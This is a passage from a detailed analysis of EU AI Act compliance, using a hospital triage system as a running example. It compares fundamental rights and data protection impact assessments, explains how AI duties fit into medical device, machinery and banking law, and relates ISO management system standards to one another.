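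Anyone who shares these concerns has reason to fear that the DPIA will absorb the FRIA. Most organisations that handle sensitive data already have a data protection officer and a form and routine for DPIAs, but few have anyone in charge of fundamental rights. A data protection officer who was also given the FRIA would naturally treat it as an appendix to the DPIA. While the Act was still under negotiation, *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023) examined whether DPIAs were sufficient to protect fundamental rights.

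### What the Omnibus changed in Article 27

Legislators kept the FRIA and made it easier to reuse a DPIA. Under the original Article 27(4), if a DPIA already met any of the FRIA duties, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. The Act did not explain "complement", so a deployer could think it should write only the missing parts or a complete FRIA consistent with the DPIA.

Under the amended paragraph, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a deployer whose DPIA already meets a FRIA duty may cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA, copy the relevant parts into it, or write everything again. Article 27(5) now requires the official questionnaire to leave room for cross-references and copied parts where relevant.

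Each option has a drawback. If the FRIA contains only "see DPIA, section 4.1", the hospital has one text to keep up to date, but the market surveillance authority may not have the DPIA. Article 27(3) requires the hospital to submit the completed questionnaire and does not mention attachments. The hospital may also be reluctant to send the whole DPIA because it describes security measures. Copied text can be read on its own but goes out of date. If the hospital cuts its night shift from two nurses to one and corrects only the DPIA, the authority's copy of the FRIA will still list two.

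It would be sensible to copy short facts, such as the launch date, with the version number of the DPIA they came from. For longer analysis, the hospital could give a reference and attach the relevant pages.

The new text no longer includes the word "complement", which at least made clear to deployers that a FRIA should add something. The remaining protection is the condition at the start of the paragraph, which lets a deployer refer to the DPIA only where the DPIA already meets the duty. If the hospital's DPIA does not discuss older patients, a reference to it does not satisfy element (d), but an official would have to open the DPIA to notice.

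Article 27(2) allows a different kind of reuse and has not changed in substance. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. The Act does not define "similar". If the regional government runs a second hospital with the same software, it could reuse the description of the process almost word for word. But the staffing and patients might differ, and in a town with many retired people the risk to patients over 75 would affect a much larger share of arrivals.

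A provider's assessment has a narrower use. The triage supplier knows the software's error rates by age group, but cannot know how many nurses each customer has at night. Suppliers may well start offering hospitals FRIAs with most of the answers filled in. This would save hospitals time, but also let sellers describe the risks of their own products.

The deployer must update the information when it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. This leaves the judgement to the hospital, which won't notice a change unless it checks. It could solve this by using one list of events to prompt a review of both assessments, such as a new software version, a change in night staffing, or a serious complaint.

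### The official forms

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the FRIA questionnaire. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it follows the order of the six elements. A draft explanatory notice explains which deployers need to carry out a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations.

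Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it to prepare the FRIA and to notify the market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an online version that deployers can fill in on its AI Act information platform. Anyone may comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission has invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. It said it might have to choose among applicants to get a balance of sizes, countries and uses. The test could provide the first useful figures on how long a FRIA takes, if the Commission asks participants to record their hours.

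The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities work together, has drafted a form for the data protection impact assessment. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has seven parts: an overview, a description of the processing, an analysis of its lawfulness and safeguards, necessity and proportionality, risks, the involvement of interested parties, and a decision. For the decision, the organisation can reject the processing, consult the data protection authority, approve the processing, or approve it on conditions that it must write down.

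This last part of the form could do the most good because its first option is "REJECTED: The processing must be abandoned," and anyone filling in the form has to pass over that box to reach approval. According to a footnote, a risk with extremely serious consequences may be unacceptable however rarely it occurs. That reminder could help organisations that multiply likelihood by severity, since this method gives a rare missed heart attack a modest score.

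Organisations do not have to use this template. EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains that they may analyse risk by any method they prefer. But after the public consultation, which closed on 9 June, every data protection authority will start to adopt the template, either as its only form or as a "meta-template" that its national form must be compatible with. A meta-template sets what information a form must collect and lets national authorities decide how to arrange it. A hospital group with sites in two countries could then use the same answers in both national forms.

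Businesses worried that the voluntary form would become compulsory in practice. DOT Europe (2026), which represents internet companies, objected that the template generally does not separate mandatory from optional information, so organisations may think they must fill in every field. The banking federation EBF (2026) asked the EDPB to let organisations refer to existing documents, such as risk assessments and records of processing. Deployers have now won the same concession for the FRIA.

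CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, was more relaxed. It welcomed a common structure but commented that a template's practical value depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis. *One template to rule them all*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the EDPB's explainer describes "certain redundancy between sections" as intentional, so that readers can trace a point through the document. This repetition adds length but is tolerable within one form. If the hospital copies several versions of the same risk into its FRIA, however, it will have to keep them all consistent.

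The hospital must use the Commission's form for the FRIA but may use any form for the DPIA. If it wants a joint document, it should design the DPIA so that the answers fit into the FRIA questionnaire, because a joint form of its own would not be acceptable as the final FRIA.

### Catalonia's method and other tools

Catalonia already has a joint form, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. It opens with a shared description of the project, including the personal data, the operations and the AI system. It then has one check for whether the organisation must carry out a DPIA and another for whether it must carry out a FRIA, followed by a separate part for each assessment. The opening questions include whether the project uses an AI practice that the Act prohibits and whether a less intrusive method would give the same results. Both are useful to ask before starting the rest of the form.

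Keeping the two parts separate means that the hospital can send the FRIA to one authority without the DPIA. But the template's proportions would worry people who fear that the DPIA will overshadow the FRIA. Of its 64 pages, nine describe the project, seven contain the two checks, 40 cover the DPIA and five cover the FRIA. Page counts exaggerate the difference, because the FRIA part consists mostly of rating tables that are reused for each right. Still, the FRIA comes near the end, and an employee who is tired by then will have little energy left to assess rights such as the right to health care.

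Those tables come from the method that the Catalan Data Protection Authority, APDCAT, presented to the Catalan parliament in January 2025 after trying it on four real cases. For each right, the assessor rates how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, which together give the likelihood. The assessor then rates how serious the harm is and how much effort it would take to reverse, which together give the severity. Likelihood and severity together determine the overall level for that right.

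On 7 October 2026 APDCAT released free software for this. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, gives four ratings for each, adds measures against the risks, and then sees the remaining risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program runs on the user's computer, makes no remote connections, and exports the report to PDF or Word. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. APDCAT's data protection officer said at a 2025 conference that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were already using the method as a reference.

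The four ratings give the hospital more information than a single score would. For patients over 75, for example, a missed heart attack is an extremely grave harm to the right to health care, and often impossible to reverse. If a nurse rechecks every older patient with a low rating, the probability of a missed heart attack falls, but its gravity and reversibility don't change. An employee who lowers all four ratings after adding the recheck has made a mistake that any reviewer can see. The ratings are still the employee's judgement, and no one appears to have publicly compared the ratings in the four Catalan cases with what later happened.

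The Commission's research department recommends much the same approach to scientists who apply for EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note dated May 2026, gives a method for projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The note is explicitly not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the note does not mention the Omnibus and that the websites it cites were consulted in early 2024.

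In the note, each right gets its own level, from low to very high. Mantelero rejects numerical scores and averages across rights, because an average can hide a serious risk to one right. If the triage software posed a low risk to privacy and freedom of expression but a very high risk to equal treatment, the hospital could average the three and report a moderate risk while older patients faced a very high one.

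Public authorities that want more guidance on the process can use ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. Researchers at ADAPT, an Irish research centre, have explored a tool that would reuse DPIA answers in a FRIA. It could reliably copy facts such as the launch date and the number of patients, but it could also copy a paragraph on risk that someone wrote with data leaks in mind, making the FRIA look complete even if it overlooked risks to other rights.

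### Guidelines that have not arrived

The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which should help organisations decide how much of one assessment they can reuse for the other. *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU institutions, expected them in early 2026. In their joint opinion on the draft Omnibus, the EDPB and EDPS said only "later this year."

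By March 2026 the plan was to publish draft guidance for consultation in the coming months. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an EU official saying that the work would not wait for the Omnibus. When Parliament approved the Omnibus, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) still forecast a first draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public draft, so a final version this year is very unlikely.

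Because of the delay, the Commission may finalise its FRIA questionnaire, and national authorities may adopt the DPIA template, before anyone has officially explained how the two relate. A hospital that builds a joint form now should expect to revise it and should probably keep it simple.

### The hospital's two forms, field by field

The hospital will almost certainly write the DPIA first, because it is already due. The table shows how fully the fields in the EDPB's draft template would cover the six elements of Article 27(1).

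| FRIA element | Nearest DPIA field | Reuse | What the hospital still has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes | Functional description of the processing | Extend | When the nurse sees the urgency level, and who can change it |
| (b) Period and frequency | Planned launch and end dates; scope of the processing | Copy | Nothing, if the DPIA gives the hours of use and the number of patients |
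| (c) People affected | Categories of data subjects and vulnerable groups | Extend | Groups within the patients, and people whom another patient's score affects |
| (d) Risks of harm | Threats and impacts on rights and freedoms | Extend | Medical harm and unequal error rates, with the supplier's figures |
| (e) Human oversight | Measures on solely automated decisions | Mostly new | Names, training and authority of the staff, and cover at night |
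| (f) If harm occurs | Action plan; measures for data subjects' rights | Mostly new | When to switch the software off, who tells the patient, who handles complaints |

Only element (b) is copied unchanged. The employee takes the launch date and the scope of use from the DPIA and adds the version number.

For element (a), the DPIA describes how the software collects a patient's vital signs, combines them with earlier records, stores the result and eventually deletes it. The FRIA has to describe how the nurse uses the software. If the nurse sees the urgency level before examining the patient, it may influence the examination. If the nurse has to enter a judgement first, the software works as a second opinion. The DPIA could be accurate and complete without recording which order the hospital has chosen.

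Element (c) also needs more than text copied from the DPIA. The DPIA names patients as data subjects and may mention older people as a vulnerable group. But the software puts patients in a queue, so an error about one patient can affect others. A man whose own level is correct may wait an extra hour because the software overrated the three people ahead of him. Since the error didn't come from his data, an assessment of how his data is processed is unlikely to reveal the harm.

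Element (d) takes the most work. A typical DPIA entry might be "inaccurate score delays treatment", with a likelihood and a severity. Suppose the supplier's figures show that the software underrates 4% of urgent patients under 75 and 9% of those over 75. If the hospital sees 1,000 urgent patients over 75 a year, the software will underrate about 90 of them, 50 more than at the younger patients' rate. The FRIA entry should give both error rates and explain why they differ. Since the hospital needs these rates in both assessments, it should enter them in the DPIA and copy them into the FRIA.

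Under element (e), the hospital has to explain who will catch those 90 patients. The EDPB's template has a field for the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and the hospital can truthfully write there that a nurse makes the final decision. That is only part of the answer the FRIA requires, because one nurse on duty after midnight, with 12 people waiting, may confirm the software's level every time.

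Element (f) is almost entirely new, because the DPIA's action plan is mainly about reducing risks in advance. The hospital needs to decide, for example, to suspend the software if it underrates more than a fixed share of urgent patients in a month. It also needs someone to handle complaints from families. The hospital's privacy staff know what to do when a family exercises its GDPR right to a copy of its data, but their procedure has no obvious place for a family asking why their mother waited four hours.

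Several DPIA fields, including the legal basis for using health data, storage periods and transfers outside the EU, have no counterpart in the FRIA and should stay in the DPIA. Article 27 also lacks three other DPIA fields that the hospital would do well to use for both assessments: the data protection officer's advice, the views of patients or their representatives, and the final decision. An afternoon talking with older patients can inform both documents if the hospital asks about waiting and pain as well as data.

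The approval decision is the most important part to join. If the data protection officer approves the software in the spring and someone else writes the FRIA in the autumn, that person will be assessing a system the hospital has already approved. The hospital's management could avoid this by making one decision after both assessments. It could then use the DPIA template's conditional approval option for conditions from either document, such as having a second night nurse.

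### Rights that a DPIA-first form tends to miss

In the ethics note, Mantelero concludes from an analysis of DPIA practice that DPIAs pay little attention to fundamental rights other than data protection. He argues that assessors who look at other rights through a DPIA end up justifying their decisions in data protection terms. A hospital might, for instance, accept a risk to older patients because it collects no more data than it needs, even though limiting data collection doesn't address that risk.

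The layout of the EDPB's template makes this mistake easy. It has a column for the impact on "data subjects' rights and freedoms" but lists no rights beyond those in the GDPR, so the assessor has to think of any others. The Catalan software makes the user select the affected rights before rating anything. The hospital could get much of the same benefit by adding a list of the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, about a page long, to its DPIA.

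Equal treatment is the right most at risk for the triage patients. The DPIA template has checkboxes for special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but none for age, sex or the language a person speaks. A careful employee will tick "health" and may never consider that the software's errors vary with patients' age. Someone who describes chest pain through an interpreter may also get a worse result, even though no data about their language has leaked.

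The right to health care is easily overlooked for a similar reason. A data protection officer will naturally look for wrongful access, loss and misuse, but the software could be free of all three and still send the wrong people to the waiting room. The ethics note gives the example of AI in personalised medicine, which may harm both the right to health and the right to non-discrimination if it is biased or under-represents some groups.

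Some harms fall on people who belong to several groups at once. An older woman with diabetes who speaks little of the local language belongs to four groups, and the software may work tolerably for each group but badly for her. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine the FRIA with such combinations in mind and argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights that the AI Act identifies. Testing every combination is impossible because the groups quickly become too small to give reliable error rates, but nurses can often name the two or three combinations that worry them.

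The staff have rights too. If the software logs each time a nurse overrules it, a manager could use the log to judge the nurse, who may then stop overruling the software. A DPIA will list the log as personal data and set a storage period, but it may not cover whether the log makes oversight less effective. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and the hospital could raise the question with them then.

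Patients also need a way to challenge what happened to them. The GDPR gives them rights to see and correct their data, which a DPIA covers in detail, but correcting data does not help a patient who was given the wrong level from correct data. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, the hospital must tell patients that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A waiting-room notice could meet that duty, but a patient who arrives by ambulance may never see it, so the hospital should also put the information in the discharge letter, with the name of the person who handles complaints.

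## Fitting AI requirements into medical device, machinery and financial regulation

The hospital writes both of its assessments, so it can combine them itself. The company that sells the hospital its triage software depends more on how legislators have connected the laws. As a maker of medical devices, the company already analyses hazards, keeps a technical file and answers to a notified body. The AI Act also requires a risk process, a technical file and a conformity assessment.

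The EU has three ways to spare such companies duplicate work. Under integration, the AI Act applies in full, but a company may fulfil its duties through the procedures its sector's law already requires. Under absorption, a product is exempt from most of the AI Act, and the sector's law sets the AI rules instead. Under disapplication, the Commission lifts a particular AI Act duty because the sector's law already gives equal protection.

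| Technique | Who can use it | Which law contains the AI duties | What a company saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Makers of medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | AI Act | Parallel procedures and files |
| Absorption | Makers of machinery | Machinery law, once the Commission has added them | Most dealings with the AI Act |
| Disapplication | Makers of products that the Commission selects | Sector law, for the duties concerned | The AI Act duty itself |

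### Integration: one process, one file, one assessment

Makers of products covered by the laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, must comply with both the AI Act and their own sector's law. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 8(2) makes them responsible for every requirement of both, but lets them include their AI testing, reports and documents in the files and procedures that the sector's law requires. Article 9(10) gives the same choice for risk management, and Article 17(3) for the quality management system. A company may also keep its AI risk process separate.

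The maker of a Section A product has no such choice about the technical file. Under Article 11(2), it must draw up a single set of documents for both laws. Under Article 43(3), it follows the sector's own conformity procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements along with everything else. The company then signs one declaration of conformity and puts one CE marking on the product.

All this depends on notified bodies that understand both AI and their sector, and a state has to designate a body under each law. The Omnibus added Article 28(8) to speed up designation. A body can now apply once and go through one assessment to work under both the AI Act and its sector's law, if the sector's law has such a procedure. Bodies already designated under a sector's law can use the same route. One AI designation then counts for every Section A law the body works under.

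The body also has to state which kinds of AI it can judge, using a new list of codes. For the triage software, the supplier would probably need a body with the code for medical devices and the codes for AI that processes structured data (the vital signs) and text (the patient's complaint). A body whose only AI experience is with X-ray software might hold only the image code, so the supplier should check a body's codes before joining its queue.

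Medical device bodies' temporary power to assess AI requirements may expire before device makers need it. Bodies with a device designation may assess these requirements for a while without an AI designation, if authorities have already checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months, so it would end six months before the AI duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, and device makers would need a fully designated body from the first day. However, Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that applies in time may be able to continue while it waits.

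### Absorption: machinery

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, which covers products from presses to robots, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already included cars, trains and aircraft. Almost none of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, and each sector's own rules are supposed to incorporate the AI requirements later.

The European Commission had not proposed the machinery move. In November 2025 it planned only guidelines on how the AI Act and machinery law fit together. It also expected its amendments to leave the Act's effect on fundamental rights unchanged, because they did not touch the substantive requirements. The machinery move came later, in the negotiations with Parliament and the Council, so that expectation did not take it into account.

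The European Union's amending regulation requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements through delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament or the Council can veto. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a maker that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards gets the same benefit under machinery law as under the AI Act.

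*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety rules, explains that a manufacturer will not have to separately assess its AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law.

However, makers may get little notice of the final wording, which could appear in the spring of 2028. The Commission's only deadline is the date the rules must apply, and Parliament and the Council have up to four months to object to each delegated act.

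The AI Act's duties for deployers include putting trained people in charge of a high-risk system, keeping its logs and telling workers about it. These duties do not apply to Section B products, so the Act does not impose them on factories that use the machines. The Commission is not required to carry these duties over either. General workplace safety law still protects the workers, but it was not written with these duties in mind.

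Sector law can absorb the AI Act's requirements weakly, as in aviation. The Commission has to take them "into account" when it adopts new aviation rules on AI safety components, and the Omnibus sets no date for those rules.

### Disapplication: the new Article 2(13)

Article 2(13), which the Omnibus added, lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in Section A products. Those articles contain most of a provider's work, from risk management and data quality to record-keeping. The Commission may do this only to the extent that both of these conditions hold:

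- the sector's law gives an equal or higher level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights than the duty in question
- the limitation does not lower the AI Act's overall level of protection

The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify which systems and duties each limitation covers, its conditions and its extent. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, extendable by another three, so an act adopted on the deadline might not take effect until February 2028. The supplier's first AI duties begin in December 2027, so it cannot count on the limitations being in force by then.

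Article 2(13) may not help the supplier of the triage software, because it covers products that are high-risk through Annex I, and the software is also high-risk through Annex III. If the Commission lifts a duty for medical devices, the supplier might still be bound by it through Annex III. The delegated acts could settle this.

The preamble describes the AI Act as dealing with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and opacity, and as complementing product law without duplicating it. If that is right, the Commission will find few equivalent requirements, and most of them will be procedural. For example, both the AI Act and device law require a manufacturer to keep its technical documents for at least ten years, so the Commission could drop the AI Act's requirement with no loss to patients.

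Disapplying a requirement is riskier than integrating it when someone makes a mistake. Under integration, the notified body still checks the requirement, so it should notice if the supplier forgets to examine its data for bias. If the Commission disapplies the duty because it wrongly decides that device law covers bias, the notified body has no reason to check.

### Why medical devices stayed under both laws

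Device makers wanted the same treatment that machine makers got. Their European association, MedTech Europe, and its German counterpart, BVMed, argued for a single route through device law, and Parliament proposed moving device law to Section B. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the final compromise instead reaffirmed that the AI Act applies across sectors. AI devices that need a notified body therefore remain under both laws.

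The official reasons do not explain why machinery and medical devices were treated differently. The preamble justifies the machinery move by the "specific nature of machinery" and the overlap with the AI Act, but a device maker could make the same argument about medicine. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European digital rights network EDRi and eight other civil society organisations, attributes the machinery result to pressure from industry and the German government.

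Legislators could also decide the matter in device law itself, which the Commission proposed simplifying in December 2025 in COM(2025) 1023. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework, leave the AI Act a limited role, and have notified bodies assess AI as part of the ordinary conformity assessment. That would be absorption, as with machinery, so its effect on patients would depend on what device law then required of AI.

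Until then, the most useful official advice is a set of questions and answers published in June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. Its main point is that the two laws apply at the same time and complement each other. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a product into a higher device class. The two bodies encourage manufacturers to build the AI duties into their existing quality management system and technical file. The application dates in the document are wrong because it predates the Omnibus.

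### The supplier's combined file

The table shows what the supplier of the triage software would add to its device file.

| Part of the file | Device law already requires | The AI Act adds | New entry for the triage software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Hazards to patients and staff, weighed against benefits | Risks to fundamental rights; test limits fixed in advance | Unequal treatment of patients over 75 |
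| Design | How the software works and how developers control changes | Where the training data came from, who labelled it, and its gaps | Share of records from patients over 75 |
| Testing | Clinical evidence that it works for the intended patients | Accuracy, robustness and security; checks that it works consistently | Error rates by age group |
| Instructions | Purpose, patient groups and warnings | Accuracy figures, oversight measures and how to use the logs | When a nurse should recheck an older patient |
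| After sale | Complaints, incidents and clinical follow-up | Monitoring of the AI's performance | Yearly error rates from customers |

The first row can change whether the software passes a test. Suppose the supplier tries the software on 5,000 urgent patients, of whom 1,000 are over 75. At the error rates in the earlier example, it underrates 160 of the younger patients (4%) and 90 of the older ones (9%), or 250 patients (5%) overall. If the device file allows 6% across all patients, the software passes. The AI Act requires the supplier to consider vulnerable groups where appropriate, and to judge whether the remaining risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. If the supplier responds by applying the 6% limit to each age group, the software fails because it underrates 9% of the older patients.

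The notified body then examines the file. Article 43(3) gives it some extra powers by bringing parts of the AI Act's assessment procedure into the device procedure. It can ask for access to the training and test data, demand further tests, run its own if the supplier's are inadequate, and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the supplier must retrain the model before applying again. Device law alone focuses more on how the finished software performs than on the data used to train it.

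The supplier's main gain is showing its evidence to one body instead of two. But some rules still apply separately, even with a single file. Whenever the supplier updates the model, it has to check whether device law requires the notified body to approve the change. It also has to check whether the change is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, meaning one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. The supplier can reduce this work by describing planned changes in the original file, such as a yearly retraining within fixed accuracy limits.

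Incident reporting also remains split between the AI Act and device law. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law, while the supplier reports deaths and injuries under device law. If triage software repeatedly sends older patients with heart attacks to the waiting room, the supplier may have to report the same events under both laws.

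### Banks: governance rules that count for the AI Act

Bank lending is not subject to CE marking or examination by a notified body. Credit scoring is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, so a bank that builds its own scoring model is the provider and checks its conformity itself. Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system, and under Article 17(4) a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial law is treated as meeting ten of them. It still has to meet the other three by setting up the AI Act's risk management system, monitoring the model after launch and reporting serious incidents. It may keep the AI documents and logs with the records that financial law already requires.

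Legislators wrote this form of equivalence into the AI Act themselves. It rests on the assumption that financial supervisors already examine how banks govern their systems, which is reasonable for organisation charts, document control and staff responsibilities but less obviously true of the data a model learns from.

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, finished comparing the AI Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cautions that this does not mean the AI Act and financial rules fit together seamlessly, and that a bank that satisfies its financial supervisor does not automatically comply with the AI Act. The bank may therefore need separate evidence for the two sets of rules.

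American regulators have addressed a similar problem since 2011 as model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three banking regulators issued jointly on 17 April, replaced the original guidance. It describes sound practice as keeping an inventory of models, normally validating each one before its first use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. Experts who did not build the model should challenge it, and they need enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. These principles call for a more thorough review than most hospitals give their software, and they also apply to purchased models, even when the seller keeps the code and data secret.

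The guidance is not binding, though. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

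### The manufacturers' case and the objection to it

Manufacturers argue that the people who already supervise a product understand it best, and that a second law adds cost without improving safety. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association in Brussels, welcomed the agreement on machinery in May 2026 but complained that legislators had not done the same for medical technology. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized businesses or growing start-ups, and that device makers no longer launch their products in the EU first.

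The argument about small companies is good because a supplier with one product cannot spread the cost of following two laws. The argument about product launches is weaker because the AI Act's duties for devices do not start until 2028. They cannot have caused the change, though companies may be anticipating them. If device law is the cause, moving the AI rules into it would not solve the problem.

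DIGITALEUROPE also claims that the machinery deal saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. It bases the figure on a 2025 report for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. That is well above the highest estimate in the Commission's 2021 study, which is €401,400 for setting up a quality management system and running it for a year.

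It is also doubtful how much of the €600,000 pays for duplicate work. Before the Omnibus, Article 43(3) already placed the AI requirements inside the sector's conformity assessment, and the Commission must write most of those requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A machine maker will still have to test its AI, document its data and monitor the results. The maker saves the cost of following two laws, which DIGITALEUROPE does not estimate separately.

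EDRi and its partners object that machinery law was not designed for the full range of AI risks, and they cite opacity, bias, surveillance of workers, human oversight and people's ability to contest decisions. They fear that other sectors will now ask for the same exemption. They also expect the exemption to shift the complexity elsewhere, because protection will depend on rules and standards that do not exist yet.

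That last criticism is hard to answer until the Commission publishes its delegated acts. The objection about bias is easier to test, because we can compare how the existing laws treat bias.

### Testing both sides on data bias

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for bias that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce such bias. The data must represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

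Medical device law covers part of this. A manufacturer has to specify the intended patients and show with clinical evidence that the device works for them. If it runs a clinical study, the study plan must explain how well the participants represent those patients and how the manufacturer will minimise bias. Here "bias" means anything that distorts the result, such as doctors choosing healthier patients for the new treatment. A good notified body would therefore ask the triage supplier for results on patients over 75. The manufacturers reasonably argue that device law already deals with missed heart attacks.

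Device law leaves gaps when a device is good on average but its harm is unequal. It compares overall benefits with risks, so software that outperforms nurses for most patients could pass even if it gives a minority worse results. Manufacturers are also more likely to think of patient groups in medical terms, such as age, pregnancy or kidney disease, than to test the software on people who describe their symptoms through an interpreter. Device law has no direct equivalent of Article 10's duty to examine training data for discrimination, so Article 10 appears to fail the test for disapplication, at least for bias that harms fundamental rights.

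Machinery law handles AI bias well when the bias causes injuries. Suppose a press stops when its camera system detects a hand in the danger zone, but the developers trained the system mostly on images of bare, light-skinned hands. It may miss dark-skinned or gloved hands more often. Any missed hand is a safety failure, and the Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina.

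Machinery regulation works badly when the harm is not physical. For example, a factory might use AI to set the speed of the line, and the system might rate older workers as slow. The Omnibus excludes AI that only optimises performance from the definition of a safety component, so the new machinery rules would not cover this system. Annex III of the AI Act may still cover it, because it lists systems that monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their behaviour. The gap is therefore narrower than EDRi's paper suggests, but a supplier could try to avoid Annex III by describing a monitoring tool as an efficiency tool.

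Much now depends on how the Commission carries over Article 10. The Commission must reflect the "relevant" requirements in a health and safety list, so it could keep the duty to look for bias that injures people but not bias that discriminates. Absorption may also remove a tool for finding bias. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added, lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, under strict conditions, but it is not among the few articles that apply to Section B products. On a literal reading, the maker of the press would need another legal basis, such as consent, to test its camera using data on workers' ethnic origin.

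Article 10 of the AI Act still applies in banking, so a European bank must examine its data for discrimination. Article 17(4) relaxes only the quality management duty, and Article 2(13) does not cover credit scoring, which is high-risk only through Annex III. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, banks should also have procedures for detecting and preventing bias in automated credit models. However, Article 17(4) treats ten elements of quality management as met, including the procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data. The bank also assesses its own conformity, so a supervisor who wants to know whether anyone checked for bias will have to ask.

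The American guidance supports the objection more clearly. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which in practice directs attention to the bank's losses. Suppose a bank's model refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants in general but 20% of those who recently immigrated. If 400 creditworthy recent immigrants apply in a year, the model refuses 80 of them instead of 20. At a lost profit of $200 per loan, the 60 extra refusals cost the bank $12,000. That loss is trivial to a large bank, but the refusals matter to the 60 people who needed a loan.

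Federal law still bans discrimination in lending, but on the same day the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, whose appendix covered compliance as well as financial soundness. A bank's own validation is unlikely to make up for this, because it compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

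## Using one set of controls and evidence for several audits

The company that sells the triage software can show its device and AI evidence to one notified body in a single file, but it has other auditors too. A certification body checks its information security every year, because hospitals ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in their tenders. Some customers now want to know how the company manages AI. The auditors ask many of the same questions, such as who can change the software and how the company trains its staff. The company saves work if it answers each question once and keeps one piece of evidence for all of them.

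### Adding AI to a security or quality system

Most management system standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have the same main clauses in the same order and share much of their wording. ISO/IEC 27001 for security, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI all follow this pattern, so a company certified for security can extend its existing system clause by clause.

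| Clause | Already in place for security | What ISO/IEC 42001 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | The sites and systems that the certificate covers | The company's role for each AI system, such as developer or user |
| 5. Leadership | A security policy and named managers | An AI policy and people responsible for it |
| 6. Planning | A security risk assessment | An AI risk assessment and an assessment of effects on people and society |
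| 7. Support | Training records and document control | Training for staff who build or oversee AI |
| 8. Operation | Regular risk assessments and remedies | The same for AI systems, repeated when they change |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Internal audits and management reviews | AI on the agenda of both |
| 10. Improvement | A procedure for correcting faults | AI faults in the same procedure |

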